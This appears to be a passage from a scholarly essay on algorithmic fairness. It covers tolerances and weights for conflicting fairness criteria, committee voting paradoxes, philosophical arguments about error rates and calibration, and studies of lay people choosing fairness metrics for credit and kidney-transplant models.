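In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examine how many more combinations of rates are possible with a tolerance. They rounded all rates to whole percentages and used a computer to count the combinations that fit Chouldechova's identity in both groups. Without a tolerance, they found combinations only where the base rates were equal. Over all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 without a tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were still many combinations when the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and Bell and colleagues report that differences of 10 to 15 points are common. The counts depend on the rounding, so only the comparisons between them are informative.

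Bell and colleagues derive an exact formula for a different trio: equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal accuracy (the share of a group that the tool classifies correctly). If the base rates differ by *d* and each gap may be at most *γ*, a tool qualifies exactly when its false positive and false negative rates are within 2*γ*/*d* of each other. With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 30 points apart, the two error rates may differ by up to 33 points. If the base rates are only 10 points apart, any combination of error rates qualifies. They mistakenly list accuracy among the measures that no imperfect tool can equalize together with both error rates. The invented tool has false positive and false negative rates of 20 percent in each group, so it classifies 80 percent of each group correctly.

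They also tested five real data sets. For each one, a program searched for a set of people to flag such that the two error rates and the PPV were nearly equal across groups and at most 70 percent of the flags were correct. Here are six of the 16 results in their main table.

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Shares flagged that allow a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York, women and men | 44% and 49% | Any |
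| Ukrainian mathematics exam, rural and urban students | 40% and 28% | 5 to 90% |
| Travel time in New York, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5 to 55% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5 to 10% |
| Ukrainian language exam, female and male students | 4% and 11% | None |
| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban students | 27% and 9% | None |

Eight of the 16 cases had a solution no matter how many people the program flagged, and two had no solution at any number. One of those two, the Ukrainian language exam, has base rates only 6 percentage points apart, but the higher rate is two and a half times the lower one.

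These results are too optimistic because the program used the actual outcomes to choose whom to flag. They show that a suitable set of flags exists, but not that a model could find it from information available in advance. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) describes a method closer to practice, which adjusts an existing model's outputs so that demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity are all only slightly violated. Hsu and colleagues report little loss of performance.

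Adding groups makes a tolerance harder to meet. Bell and colleagues point out that dividing people by both race and sex can widen the largest difference in base rates but never narrow it. A rule that works for men and women may therefore fail when each sex is also split into a racial majority and minority.

Smola and Smola prove a limit on a tool's signal when demographic parity and equalized odds need to hold only within set tolerances. The signal is the share the tool flags among people with the outcome minus the share it flags among people without it. If the groups' flagged shares differ by at most *α*, their error rates by at most *β* and their base rates by *d*, the signal cannot exceed (*α* + *β*)/*d* in either group. In the invented population *d* is 0.3, so tolerances of 5 percentage points each limit the signal to 0.33, about half the invented tool's 0.6. With base rates of 50 and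 40 percent, the same tolerances impose no limit.

COMPAS had a signal of 0.27 for Black defendants and 0.29 for white defendants, and the two groups' base rates differed by 12 points. Under the bound, a tool with that much signal could have gaps totalling only 3.5 points. COMPAS had a gap of about 24 points in the share of defendants flagged and 21 points in error rates. Getting close to the bound generally requires separate, partly random thresholds for each group, which the law may forbid.

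### Voting on tolerances

If members disagree about how large a gap is acceptable, the committee could ask each of them for a tolerance on each criterion and adopt the medians. But medians of linked quantities may be inconsistent with each other, as happened with the committee's base-rate estimates. The same problem occurs in Dietrich and List's economic example, where GDP is output per worker times the number of workers.

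| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the first two medians imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros instead of 2,900 billion. The averages are also inconsistent.

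Tolerances can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the base rates are 50 and 40 percent, and a supplier can build four tools. Three of them satisfy two criteria exactly and leave a gap in the third, of 6.7 points in false positive rates, 26.7 points in false negative rates or 7.3 points in PPV. The fourth has gaps of about 3 points in everything. Three members propose these tolerances, in percentage points:

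| | False positive rates | False negative rates | PPV | Tool that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 7 | 2 | 2 | The one with unequal false positive rates |
| Member 2 | 2 | 27 | 2 | The one with unequal false negative rates |
| Member 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | The one with unequal PPV |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Average | 3.7 | 10.3 | 4 | The one with 3-point gaps |

Every member's proposal is workable, but the medians exclude all four tools. The supplier could not easily build a fifth that qualifies, because if PPV stays around 80 percent and false negative rates around 20 percent, a 2-point gap in each still leaves a gap of about 4 points in false positive rates. The averages admit the fourth tool, but they would exclude every tool if the supplier offered only the other three.

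Dietrich and List prove that when three or more quantities are linked, no rule can always give consistent results while also satisfying universal domain, anonymity, independence, pairwise neutrality and reinforcement monotonicity, which requires that the result not change when a member switches to the group's own answers. The median satisfies every condition except consistency. Averaging violates reinforcement monotonicity. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, and a member who moves from 10 to 15 raises the average. The theorem therefore does not rule out averaging, and the case against it rests on examples like the GDP estimates and on how easily members can manipulate an average by exaggerating.

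Loosening a tolerance never excludes a tool, a helpful property that GDP estimates lack. A committee of nine can use this by adopting the third-highest tolerance proposed for each criterion, which is the numerical form of the seven-vote quota. By the same counting argument, for at least three members, every adopted tolerance is at least as loose as their own, so any tool that satisfies one of these members also satisfies the committee's rule. Dietrich and List call such rules quantile rules and show that members cannot manipulate them. The third-highest tolerance does set a looser standard than the median would.

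As with unidimensional alignment, the median tolerances are consistent with each other if the members line up in the same order, from strictest to most lenient, on every criterion. This may happen when members disagree about strictness in general, but not when each cares about a different criterion, as in the table. The committee could also vote on two tolerances and derive the third. If the medians for false negative rates and PPV are 2 points each, it must allow a gap of at least about 4 points in false positive rates. As with other premise-based votes, the result depends on which two criteria the committee votes on.

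Medians are easier to defend when the numbers are estimates of a fact, such as a base rate. Dietrich and List cite the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 people who guessed the weight of an ox at a fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. They prove that the median becomes more reliable as a group grows if members judge independently and each has less than a 50% chance of overestimating and less than a 50% chance of underestimating. If members share misleading evidence, such as distorted arrest records, even a very large group can be wrong. A committee can't use such a theorem to decide how many points of unfairness to tolerate, because there is no measured quantity for its members to estimate.

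### Giving each criterion a weight

Under a 10-point tolerance, a gap of 9.9 points is acceptable and one of 10.1 points is a violation, however good the tool is otherwise. With weights, the committee instead scores each tool on all the criteria and picks the one with the best weighted total. Kinney argues that anyone who cares about several measures of fairness and accuracy should combine them in a weighted sum.

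Kinney's argument adapts a theorem about combining people's preferences that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. For each measure, Kinney imagines a judge who cares only about that measure. He then considers lotteries, in which chance determines how well a tool will score. His central assumption is that if every judge is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall evaluation must rate them equally.

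An example shows why this leads to a sum. Suppose a tool can be good or bad on each of two measures. In the first lottery, it has an equal chance of being good on both or bad on both. In the second, it has an equal chance of being good only on the first measure or good only on the second. A judge who cares about one measure sees a 50 percent chance of a good result either way, so both judges are indifferent. If *V* is the overall value, the assumption then requires:

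*V*(good, good) + *V*(bad, bad) = *V*(good, bad) + *V*(bad, good)

Improving the first measure therefore adds the same value whether the second is good or bad, so the overall value is a sum of separate contributions. Each contribution need not be proportional to its measure, since someone might care a lot about reducing a gap from 20 to 10 points and very little about reducing it from 2 to 1.

A reasonable objection is that the second lottery is better because it never produces a tool that is bad in every respect. Kinney discusses a similar objection by the philosophers Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who hold that groups should judge risky choices by how people eventually fare as well as by their prospects beforehand. He accepts that the objection has force when the interests belong to real people, but replies that his judges are imaginary, so nobody is left badly off. This reply is convincing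 for one person weighing several aims, but less convincing for a bail tool, where some of the measures represent the interests of people who might be wrongly jailed because of the tool.

Kinney also says that the sum can include terms that depend on several measures at once. This answers the objection but makes the theorem much less informative, since almost any way of evaluating tools then counts as a weighted sum. The theorem does not guarantee that the weights are positive, so it implies that more fairness counts in a tool's favour only with a further assumption. He notes that the result fails if one assumes only that the overall evaluation must prefer a lottery that every judge prefers.

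To show how the weights work, Kinney applied the method to 7,212 COMPAS scores. He measured accuracy with the Brier score (−0.459) and the logarithmic score (−0.740), both of which are best at zero. He measured fairness by the gap between the rates at which the tool wrongly predicted reoffending, 44 percent for Black defendants and 29 percent for everyone else, and recorded it as −0.145. He then set the value of each result at 1 divided by its size, giving 2.18 and 1.35 for accuracy and 6.90 for fairness. On these numbers, people who care only about fairness should think most highly of COMPAS.

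Kinney admits that this is strange, given what ProPublica found. He suggests either accepting that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair, or using a logarithm to judge unfairness more severely, which lowers 6.90 to 1.93 and puts the Brier score ahead. But the 6.90 depends on the units. If he had recorded the gap as 14.5 percentage points instead of 0.145, its value would have been 0.07 and fairness would have come last. He warns against reading much into a single total and recommends using totals to compare tools.

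Weights used this way can settle the choice in the invented population. The three tools that satisfy two criteria each fail the third, with gaps of 15 points in false positive rates, 60 points in false negative rates and 30 points in PPV, respectively. If a point counts the same on all three measures, the tool with unequal false positive rates wins. If a point in false positive rates counts more than twice as much as a point in the other two, the tool that satisfies equalized odds wins. The committee can rank every tool by its total, so it cannot end up with a list of criteria that no tool can satisfy.

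The committee still has to agree on the weights, which Kinney intentionally leaves to "a deliberative process". His theorem concerns one evaluator, but a committee has several. Each of the three tools fails a different criterion, so members can rank the tools in any order, depending on their weights. Majority votes between pairs of tools can then produce the kind of cycle described in the previous section.

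Averaging the members' weights avoids cycles but rewards exaggeration. Suppose the choice is between the tool with unequal false positive rates and the tool with unequal PPV, and three members each divide 100 points of weight between those two criteria. They give false positive rates 80, 55 and 55 points. The average is 63, just below the two thirds that the equalized-odds tool needs to win. If the first member claims 100 instead of 80, the average rises to 70 and that member's favourite wins. The median is 55 in either case, so it is the better rule when the dispute is over a single number like this, and no inconsistency can arise.

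### Are unequal false positive rates unfair?

If fairness does not require one of the conflicting criteria, the committee can drop it without setting tolerances or weights. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. His main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course. In both sections, 80 percent of the papers that get a B deserve it, and the other 20 percent deserve an A.

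| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

A student in section 2 whose A paper got a B complains that this mistake was four times as likely to happen to him as it would have been in section 1. Long thinks the complaint is wrong because the teacher applied the same standard in both sections, which leaves the student no reason to wish he had been in the other one. Without such a reason, he has no complaint about how the teacher treated his section, though he can still complain that his own grade is a mistake.

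Whether the student would have done better in section 1 depends on how the teacher grades. If she looks only at the paper, he would have got the same B there, and the A papers in section 2 are just harder to tell from Bs. If she marks borderline papers down because the section is weak, moving would have helped him. The argument is therefore strongest for tools that ignore group membership, as COMPAS ignores race, and weaker for tools that use it. Calibration sometimes requires using it, because the same record can indicate different risks in different groups.

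Long also points out that when scores are calibrated and base rates differ, equalizing false positive rates generally requires different thresholds for different groups, so two people with the same risk are treated differently. In a bail system this would favour Black defendants, which many people find appealing. But if a city used the same scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, and some would be denied money that white defendants at the same risk received. Long concludes that fairness gives no reason, not even a weak one, to equalize the rates as such.

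He traces the opposite intuition to cases where we already know the facts. If 150 people are short enough to join a caving trip but only 120 can go, a fair lottery gives every man and woman among them the same 20 percent chance of missing out. A judge deciding on bail cannot hold such a lottery, because nobody knows which defendants would not reoffend.

Long argues that fairness is mainly about thresholds, which should reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly detaining someone is four times as bad as wrongly releasing someone, the court should detain only people whose risk is above 80 percent. Chouldechova cites cost estimates on which wrongful release is the worse mistake, which would put the threshold below 28 percent. Once the thresholds are right, fairness requires calibration. If a score of 8 meant an 80 percent risk for white defendants but a 60 percent risk for Black defendants,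 a court that detained everyone who scored 8 would in effect use a lower risk threshold for Black defendants.

The philosopher Brian Hedden reaches a similar conclusion with an example about coins. Each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. Suppose one room has ten coins with an 80 percent chance of heads and ten with a 20 percent chance, while a second room has five of the first kind and fifteen of the second. The expected false positive rates are 20 percent in the first room and 8 percent in the second, yet no other predictions would be fairer to anyone. If the coins predicted to land heads had a 90 percent chance of doing so in one room and a 60 percent chance in the other, PPV would differ as well. Hedden concludes that, of the usual criteria, only calibration within groups might be necessary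 for fairness. His argument depends on the markings being accurate, and critics of arrest data deny that risk estimates based on those data are.

Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If a neighbourhood loses many people to needless detention, each further case may do more damage to families and employers. That extra harm, rather than the inequality in rates, would justify a higher threshold for its residents. Unequal rates can also be a sign of poor calibration or deeper inequality, so they are a reason to examine a tool more closely.

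### When calibration matters

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on how people use the predictions. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which on the definition they adopt usually means that a type of act leaves members of a socially important group worse off than others. They describe one case where a lack of calibration does this and one where it does not.

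In the first case, Ann and Bob use a service that predicts each person's chance of enjoying a film. Watching a good film is worth +1 to them, watching a bad one −1 and not watching 0, so each should watch a film only if the chance of enjoying it is above one half. If women's scores are accurate and men's are not, Bob will watch films he should skip and skip films he should watch. Over time, men end up worse off than women.

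Equal error rates would not solve this. Suppose the service wrongly recommends films to men and women equally often, but a wrongly recommended film has a 10 percent chance of pleasing a man and a 40 percent chance of pleasing a woman. The average loss per mistake is then 0.8 for a man and 0.2 for a woman.

In the second case, a judge decides on parole using the labels "high risk" and "low risk". The judge starts from calibrated scores but sets different thresholds for men and women to make their error rates equal. The same label then corresponds to a different risk for each sex, which violates predictive parity. Loi and Heitz assume that the only harm is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. This happens to the same share of such people in both groups, so neither group is worse off and the judge does not discriminate. They conclude that fairness requires calibration in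 some uses but not in others.

This conclusion depends on how one counts harm. The invented tool's error rates are equal for both groups, but if the judge followed its labels, group B would have 16 wrongful detentions per 100 members and group A only 10. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging over the whole group can change the result, and suggest that people who would not reoffend may deserve to be considered separately. Long could also object that the judge treats a man and a woman differently when their risk is the same. He thinks this is fair only if a mistake is worse for one than for the other.

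If all nine committee members accepted Long's argument, and its analogue for false negative rates, they would drop both error-rate criteria and keep predictive parity, which is close to what he requires. If they all thought a bail tool resembled the parole case, they would drop predictive parity and adopt equalized odds. But if the arguments persuaded only some of them, a vote on which criteria to drop would repeat the original vote in another form, and the committee would keep all three criteria, by 7–2, 6–3 and 5–4.

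### Criteria as reasons

The committee could also change what a yes vote means, so that each criterion is a reason rather than a requirement. Meeting it would count in a tool's favour, but other considerations could outweigh it. Someone who has promised to visit two friends on the same evening has a reason to visit each. She can consistently accept both reasons, although she cannot keep both promises. Likewise, the committee of nine can consistently accept, by separate majorities, that unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates and unequal PPV each count against a tool.

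On this view, base rates limit which tools can exist, but they don't affect which reasons are good. Any combination of answers is possible, so the only minimal inconsistent sets on the ballot are pairs of a statement and its negation, and majority voting always gives a consistent result. Smola and Smola similarly compare unfairness to a budget that a designer must decide how to spend. They suggest that equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice and equal selection rates in hiring.

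The philosophical dispute then becomes a dispute about weights. Long gives unequal false positive rates a weight of zero, while for Loi and Heitz the weight depends on what the tool is for. Long complains that simply counting every criterion as part of fairness postpones the hard questions. He is partly right, because a supplier cannot test a tool against a list of reasons. After voting on the reasons, the committee still has to choose a tool, a set of tolerances or a set of weights, and its members may disagree about that as much as they did about the criteria.

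## What studies of people choosing criteria show

The committee of nine is invented, and real groups may not divide as its members do. Researchers have asked lay people to rank fairness criteria, negotiate over them and write their own. None of the studies in this section held separate votes on several criteria and then checked whether one tool could satisfy all the winning criteria. One of them, though, reports individual answers in enough detail to show what such votes might have produced.

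### Ranking eight metrics

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, came closest to observing a fairness committee. They recruited 18 people with no background in AI and showed them a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. In an individual session, each participant used an interactive tool that explained eight fairness metrics and calculated them for the model. The participants then ranked their three favourites, gave reasons and chose how large a gap they would tolerate.

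A positive prediction here means "good credit". A false negative is a creditworthy applicant whom the model rates as bad, and a false positive is an uncreditworthy applicant whom it rates as good.

| Metric | What it requires | First choices | Top-three lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Among applicants who are alike in a relevant respect, such as savings or job, the same share of each group gets a good rating | 7 | 15 |
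| Consistency | Similar applicants get the same rating | 5 | 10 |
| Counterfactual fairness | An applicant's rating would not change if only their age, gender or foreign-worker status did | 6 | 8 |
| Equalized odds | Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates | 1 | 8 |
| Equal opportunity | Equal false negative rates | 1 | 6 |
| Outcome test | Predictive parity | 0 | 3 |
| Predictive equality | Equal false positive rates | 0 | 2 |
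| Demographic parity | The same share of each group gets a good rating | 0 | 2 |

The first choices add up to 20 because two participants each ranked consistency and counterfactual fairness as tied for first. The last column, which is not in the paper, treats each top-three list as a set of approvals and leaves out a conditional choice that P13 made among equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds. With 18 voters, a majority is ten, so conditional statistical parity and consistency would pass and the other six metrics would fail.

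A ranking is weaker evidence than a vote, because people who rank several metrics are not necessarily endorsing them together. Someone who ranks equalized odds third may want it alongside the first two metrics or only as a substitute for them, and someone who leaves a metric out may have nothing against it. Luo and colleagues gave three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, and the same two metrics came out on top, with 36 and 23 points.

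Participants liked conditional statistical parity because it compares similar people. One said that a manager should be compared with other managers, since mixing job types would introduce another kind of discrimination. But the metric can be very easy to satisfy. A model that gave good ratings to all applicants with savings and to no one else would satisfy conditional statistical parity for savings, because everyone in the same savings category would get the same rating. If 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women had savings, 50 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women would get good ratings. P17 raised this problem, pointing out that age groups differ in credit history and employment, so a comparison within those categories can hide an unfair difference.

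Only three participants listed predictive parity, the criterion that supported Northpointe's side in the COMPAS dispute. This may be because all 18 stood in for applicants, and predictive parity matters most to the official who has to act on a rating. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which data scientists preferred group metrics and loan specialists preferred individual ones. A committee that included lenders might therefore have given predictive parity more votes.

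One participant, P2, listed both equalized odds and the outcome test. If base rates differ, only a trivial tool can satisfy both exactly. But P2 also accepted gaps of up to 20 percentage points between groups and 10 points between subgroups, so even this list may be consistent.

### Equalized odds and its halves

The menu in this study contained equalized odds and both of its components, equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. This kind of ballot exposes the committee of nine to the doctrinal paradox. The 18 lists show the same pattern. Anyone who wants equalized odds is committed to both components, so supporters of equalized odds also count as supporters of each component.

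| Criterion | Listed it | Listed it or equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false negative rates | 6 | 13 |
| Equal false positive rates | 2 | 10 |
| Equalized odds | 8 | 8 |

The first total is 13 instead of 14 because P8 listed both equal opportunity and equalized odds. On these numbers, majorities would adopt each half of equalized odds, by 13–5 and 10–8, but reject the whole by 8–10. The group would therefore adopt equalized odds under premise-based voting but not in a direct vote. Counting P13, whose choice was conditional, as a supporter of all three would raise the totals to 14, 11 and 9, but nine of 18 is still not a majority.

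The pattern is fragile because participants could name only three metrics. Someone who listed one half of equalized odds might have accepted the other half if allowed to name more, and two such people would give equalized odds a majority. The lists also contain no conflict with predictive parity, because too few people wanted it. They show that opinions about error rates can divide in the way the paradox requires, but not that these 18 people held such opinions.

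Researchers could test this directly by showing participants the base rates and asking them to vote yes or no separately on equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and predictive parity. They could then ask which combinations of these criteria each participant would accept. The answers would show whether any participant would accept the combination that separate majorities adopt.

### Three teams negotiate

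After the individual sessions, Luo and colleagues formed three teams of six. They put people with similar rankings in different teams so that each team would have something to negotiate. One member of Team 3 did not attend. Each team had to choose a metric or combination of metrics that all its members approved. The researchers stayed out of the discussion but had prepared a points-based vote in case a team deadlocked.

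Team 1 agreed to follow the majority. They first voted to apply group metrics to subgroups, such as young women, instead of to one characteristic at a time. They then eliminated the three least popular metrics and compared first choices, which produced a 3–3 tie between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. Two of the six members no longer backed their original first choices. P8 had ranked equal opportunity first, and P12 had not listed counterfactual fairness at all. Counting top-three lists instead would have avoided the tie, because conditional statistical parity was on five of the six lists and counterfactual fairness on three.

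The tie led the team to discuss what each metric was for. P7 argued that group metrics can give one applicant priority over another with the same income just because of group membership. P8 thought that equity between groups mattered more to society, and that preferring individual fairness would be selfish. The team then accepted P8's compromise, under which the lender would apply conditional statistical parity first and use counterfactual fairness to reconsider a case if an applicant complained.

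In Team 2, each member presented and explained a top-three list of metrics, but nobody changed their mind. P17 suggested voting on a list for the team. This failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result, and no metric was on all six lists. Conditional statistical parity was on every list except P17's. P17 then ended the deadlock by proposing conditional statistical parity followed by an individual metric. Five members wanted counterfactual fairness for the second step, while P15 wanted consistency as well, so the team took both.

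All three teams had to reach a result that everyone approved, but they applied the requirement differently. Team 1 agreed unanimously to accept majority decisions, which let it eliminate options along the way. Team 2 required unanimity to choose metrics, which gave every member a veto. It could not agree on any metrics until P17 offered a package. It did decide by majority that conditional statistical parity should apply to subgroups.

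In Team 3's debate, P10 spoke for counterfactual fairness and P18 for conditional statistical parity. P10 argued that the model should first remove the influence of age, gender and foreign-worker status, and then consider qualifications such as employment. The team accepted this order.

| | Team 1 (6 members) | Team 2 (6 members) | Team 3 (5 present) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics on most members' lists | Conditional statistical parity (5) | Conditional statistical parity (5) | Conditional statistical parity (4), equalized odds (3), consistency (3) |
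| Lists with counterfactual fairness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| What the team agreed | Conditional statistical parity, then counterfactual fairness | Conditional statistical parity, then counterfactual fairness and consistency | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity |

All three teams adopted counterfactual fairness, although no more than half the members of any team had listed it beforehand. Team 3 gave it priority and left out equalized odds, which three of its five members had listed. A criterion-by-criterion majority vote on the original lists would have produced a different rule in each team. Members may have changed their minds for good reasons, or they may have yielded to the most persistent speakers. Luo and colleagues report that a few people dominated the discussion in Team 3.

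The agreed combinations include neither error-rate criteria nor predictive parity, so they avoid the conflict between the two. The savings-only model satisfies both conditional statistical parity for savings and counterfactual fairness, since changing an applicant's gender does not change the rating. Consistency is harder to guarantee, because two otherwise similar applicants may differ in savings. The teams' rules are probably achievable, but partly because they place few limits on a model that relies on characteristics in which the groups differ.

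The word "then" is also ambiguous. It could mean a priority order like those described earlier, but in Team 1's version the second metric works more like an appeal, which can change the result for one applicant without changing the standard for the model. A regulator would have to know which meaning a team intended before writing its agreement into a rule.

### Criteria that people write themselves

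A fixed list of criteria may leave out what people care about. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) therefore let 18 people without AI training write their own criteria for a credit model. They first described fairness in their own words. They then saw the same eight metrics as examples and, with help from software and a researcher, turned their ideas into conditions that a computer could check.

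They produced 47 criteria, between one and five each. Fifteen of these applied an existing metric, eight combined several metrics, and six measured outcomes in a new way. The other 18 were rules about which information the model may use and how heavily.

The software let participants join metrics with "and" or "or", name a fallback if the first metric failed, or give each metric a weight. All eight combinations used "and". One participant, P6, said that for something to be totally fair, "it feels like it should satisfy all of them". A group whose members think this way can easily put too many criteria in its rule, because each one seems like another improvement.

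The combinations that the paper describes may be consistent. P6, for example, wanted both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity for gender, meaning that changing an applicant's gender must not affect the rating and that men and women must get good ratings equally often. A lender can meet both conditions by ignoring gender and using only information that does not differ between men and women on average, like the interest rate in Baer and colleagues' example. The quality of the resulting model depends on how well that information predicts repayment. The paper prints only some of the 47 criteria, so readers cannot check the rest.

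Participants were less strict about their lists as a whole. Of the 13 who decided how their criteria should count together, eight chose a rule of the form "*x* out of *y* must pass", and two of these eight required every criterion. The remaining five required only their most important criteria to pass. So 11 of the 13 would call a model fair even if it failed part of their list.

This matters for the theory, which has so far assumed that a tool must satisfy every accepted criterion. The committee of nine could instead adopt all three criteria by majority and require a tool to satisfy any two. Each faction's preferred tool would meet that rule, so the rule is consistent even though the three criteria conflict. It would also guarantee one more criterion than the seven-vote quota does. As under the quota, however, the supplier would decide which criteria to satisfy, the question that divided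 the committee.

Most participants also tolerated some deviation from their criteria, usually between 0 and 20 percent. P6 wanted a threshold of zero but admitted this was unlikely in practice. P3 rejected a single cutoff and proposed grades instead. A model that met at least 80 percent of the conditions would be fair, and one that met 70 to 79 percent would be partly fair.

The rules about information could cause another kind of conflict. Twelve of the 18 participants wrote such rules, and more than half of the rules excluded features from the model, such as gender, foreign-worker status or whether the applicant had a telephone. But a designer may need to treat groups differently to equalize their error rates. One majority could therefore vote for equalized odds while another voted to keep gender out of the model, and the designer might be unable to do both. Eight participants wrote both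 criteria about outcomes and rules about information, so a ballot limited to statistical criteria would leave out part of what they wanted.

### Different criteria for different features

On ballots like those in the earlier examples, people vote on whether a tool should satisfy a criterion in general. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, found that many people would not accept the question in that form. They asked participants to pick the features that deserved protection in a credit model, match each one with a metric and set a threshold. They recruited 30 people and analysed the responses of 26. The other four cared about which information the model should use to judge whether an applicant could repay, rather than how its results differed between groups.

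The 26 participants chose six features each on average and produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric. Twenty of them used different metrics for different features. One of them, P7, chose equal opportunity for foreign workers, conditional statistical parity for gender and consistency for credit history. Counterfactual fairness was the most common choice, with 31 pairs, followed by metrics that participants designed themselves, with 28. Nobody chose demographic parity. Equalized odds accounted for ten pairs, and predictive parity and equal false positive rates together accounted for at most three, judging from the published counts.

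Matching each criterion to a feature removes some conflicts. Chouldechova's identity applies to one pair of groups at a time, so a member can consistently want both error rates to be equal for foreign and domestic workers, and predictive parity between men and women. The conflict arises only if the committee applies all three criteria to the same feature.

But the agenda becomes much longer. With 20 features and eight metrics, there are 160 possible proposals, even without any new metrics. The drafter will be tempted to group them, and grouping can change the result. Suppose three members each want equalized odds for one feature, the first for gender, the second for age and the third for foreign-worker status. If they vote on whether the tool should satisfy equalized odds for at least one feature, all three vote yes. If they vote on each feature separately, every proposal fails 1–2. List's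 example of the natural habitat has the same pattern.

Near the end of the session, the researchers told participants that metrics might conflict and that satisfying all of them at once was impractical, then invited them to reorder their choices or keep the order they had. Ten of the 26 made a change. Nine reordered their features, eight of them by moving just one, and the tenth replaced a feature. This is only weak evidence about how a committee would react to a briefing on incompatible criteria, because the researchers didn't say which metrics conflicted and asked participants to reconsider the order of their choices, not to decide what to drop.

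Participants could also misjudge how criteria relate. P16 combined consistency with counterfactual fairness and thought that achieving one would bring about the other, which is not always true. A model that approved loans lasting an odd number of months and rejected the rest would ignore gender completely, but it would give two nearly identical applicants opposite decisions. A committee member with P16's belief might vote for one metric and think the other unnecessary.

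The thresholds in this study were strict. For equalized odds applied to foreign workers, the average tolerance was 3.2 percent, compared with the 10 or 20 percent that Luo and colleagues describe as common in practice. Tolerances this small do little to remove the conflict with predictive parity unless base rates are close.

### Criteria inferred from people's judgments

The results for demographic parity depend heavily on the study's method. It did badly in the two credit studies that asked people to choose among metrics, but Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, found that it matched lay people's judgments better than the alternatives.

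In the main experiment, participants compared pairs of algorithms instead of choosing a definition from a list. Each test showed ten hypothetical people, their true outcomes, and the predictions of two algorithms with the same overall accuracy. The participant had to pick the more discriminatory algorithm. A computer selected each new test based on the earlier answers, so 20 tests were enough to identify the criterion that best fitted a person's choices. Random tests would have required at least 600. The experiment compared demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and predictive parity, with about 100 online workers for each of two scenarios.

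Srivastava and colleagues had expected most people to favour equal error rates in a scenario about the risk of reoffending and equal accuracy in one about the risk of skin cancer, but demographic parity fitted participants' choices best in both. One possible reason is that people can see how many people in each group an algorithm flags more easily than they can work out its error rates. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the result also held when participants saw a menu of criteria with the rates already calculated and picked the one that showed the most discrimination.

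Several differences could explain the contrast. The later studies concerned loans, took participants an hour or more, and offered conditional statistical parity as an option, which may attract people who like equal shares but want to compare applicants in similar circumstances. Other surveys have found different preferences. According to a later paper on kidney transplants, Harrison and colleagues surveyed 502 online workers and found a preference for equal opportunity. Because the results vary, a committee cannot simply look up which criterion the public supports.

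The method used by Srivastava and colleagues assumes that each person follows one criterion, with some random mistakes, and finds the one that fits best. Even a person who cares about both error rates would be assigned a single criterion. The experiment can therefore rank criteria by popularity, but it cannot detect the overlapping views that make separate majorities incoherent.

Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, studied a model that predicts whether a surgeon will accept a donated kidney for a particular patient. They showed 75 members of the public ten donors, each with ten possible recipients, along with the model's predictions and the surgeons' decisions. The participants rated the model's fairness from 1 to 7, overall and by age, gender and race. An algorithm then searched for the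 weighted mix of six fairness criteria that best explained the whole group's ratings.

| Criterion | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Demographic parity | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Predictive parity (called "calibration" in the paper) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal "overall misclassification rate" | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

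The last two rows are the same criterion. As the paper defines them, one compares the share of actual transplants that the model predicted, and the other compares the share it missed. The two shares add up to 100 percent, so both criteria require equal false negative rates. Their gaps have opposite signs and can cancel out in the weighted sum, which makes the separate weights hard to interpret. A redundant item distorts the result here much as it can under the median rule.

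The low weights on these two criteria may also be poor evidence of what people value. The participants rated the model as reasonably fair, although its false negative rates differed widely by age and gender. The algorithm treats these ratings as a sign that participants did not care about such gaps, but they may not have noticed them. Some sets of ten recipients contained only one transplant, so a group's false negative rate could depend on a single patient.

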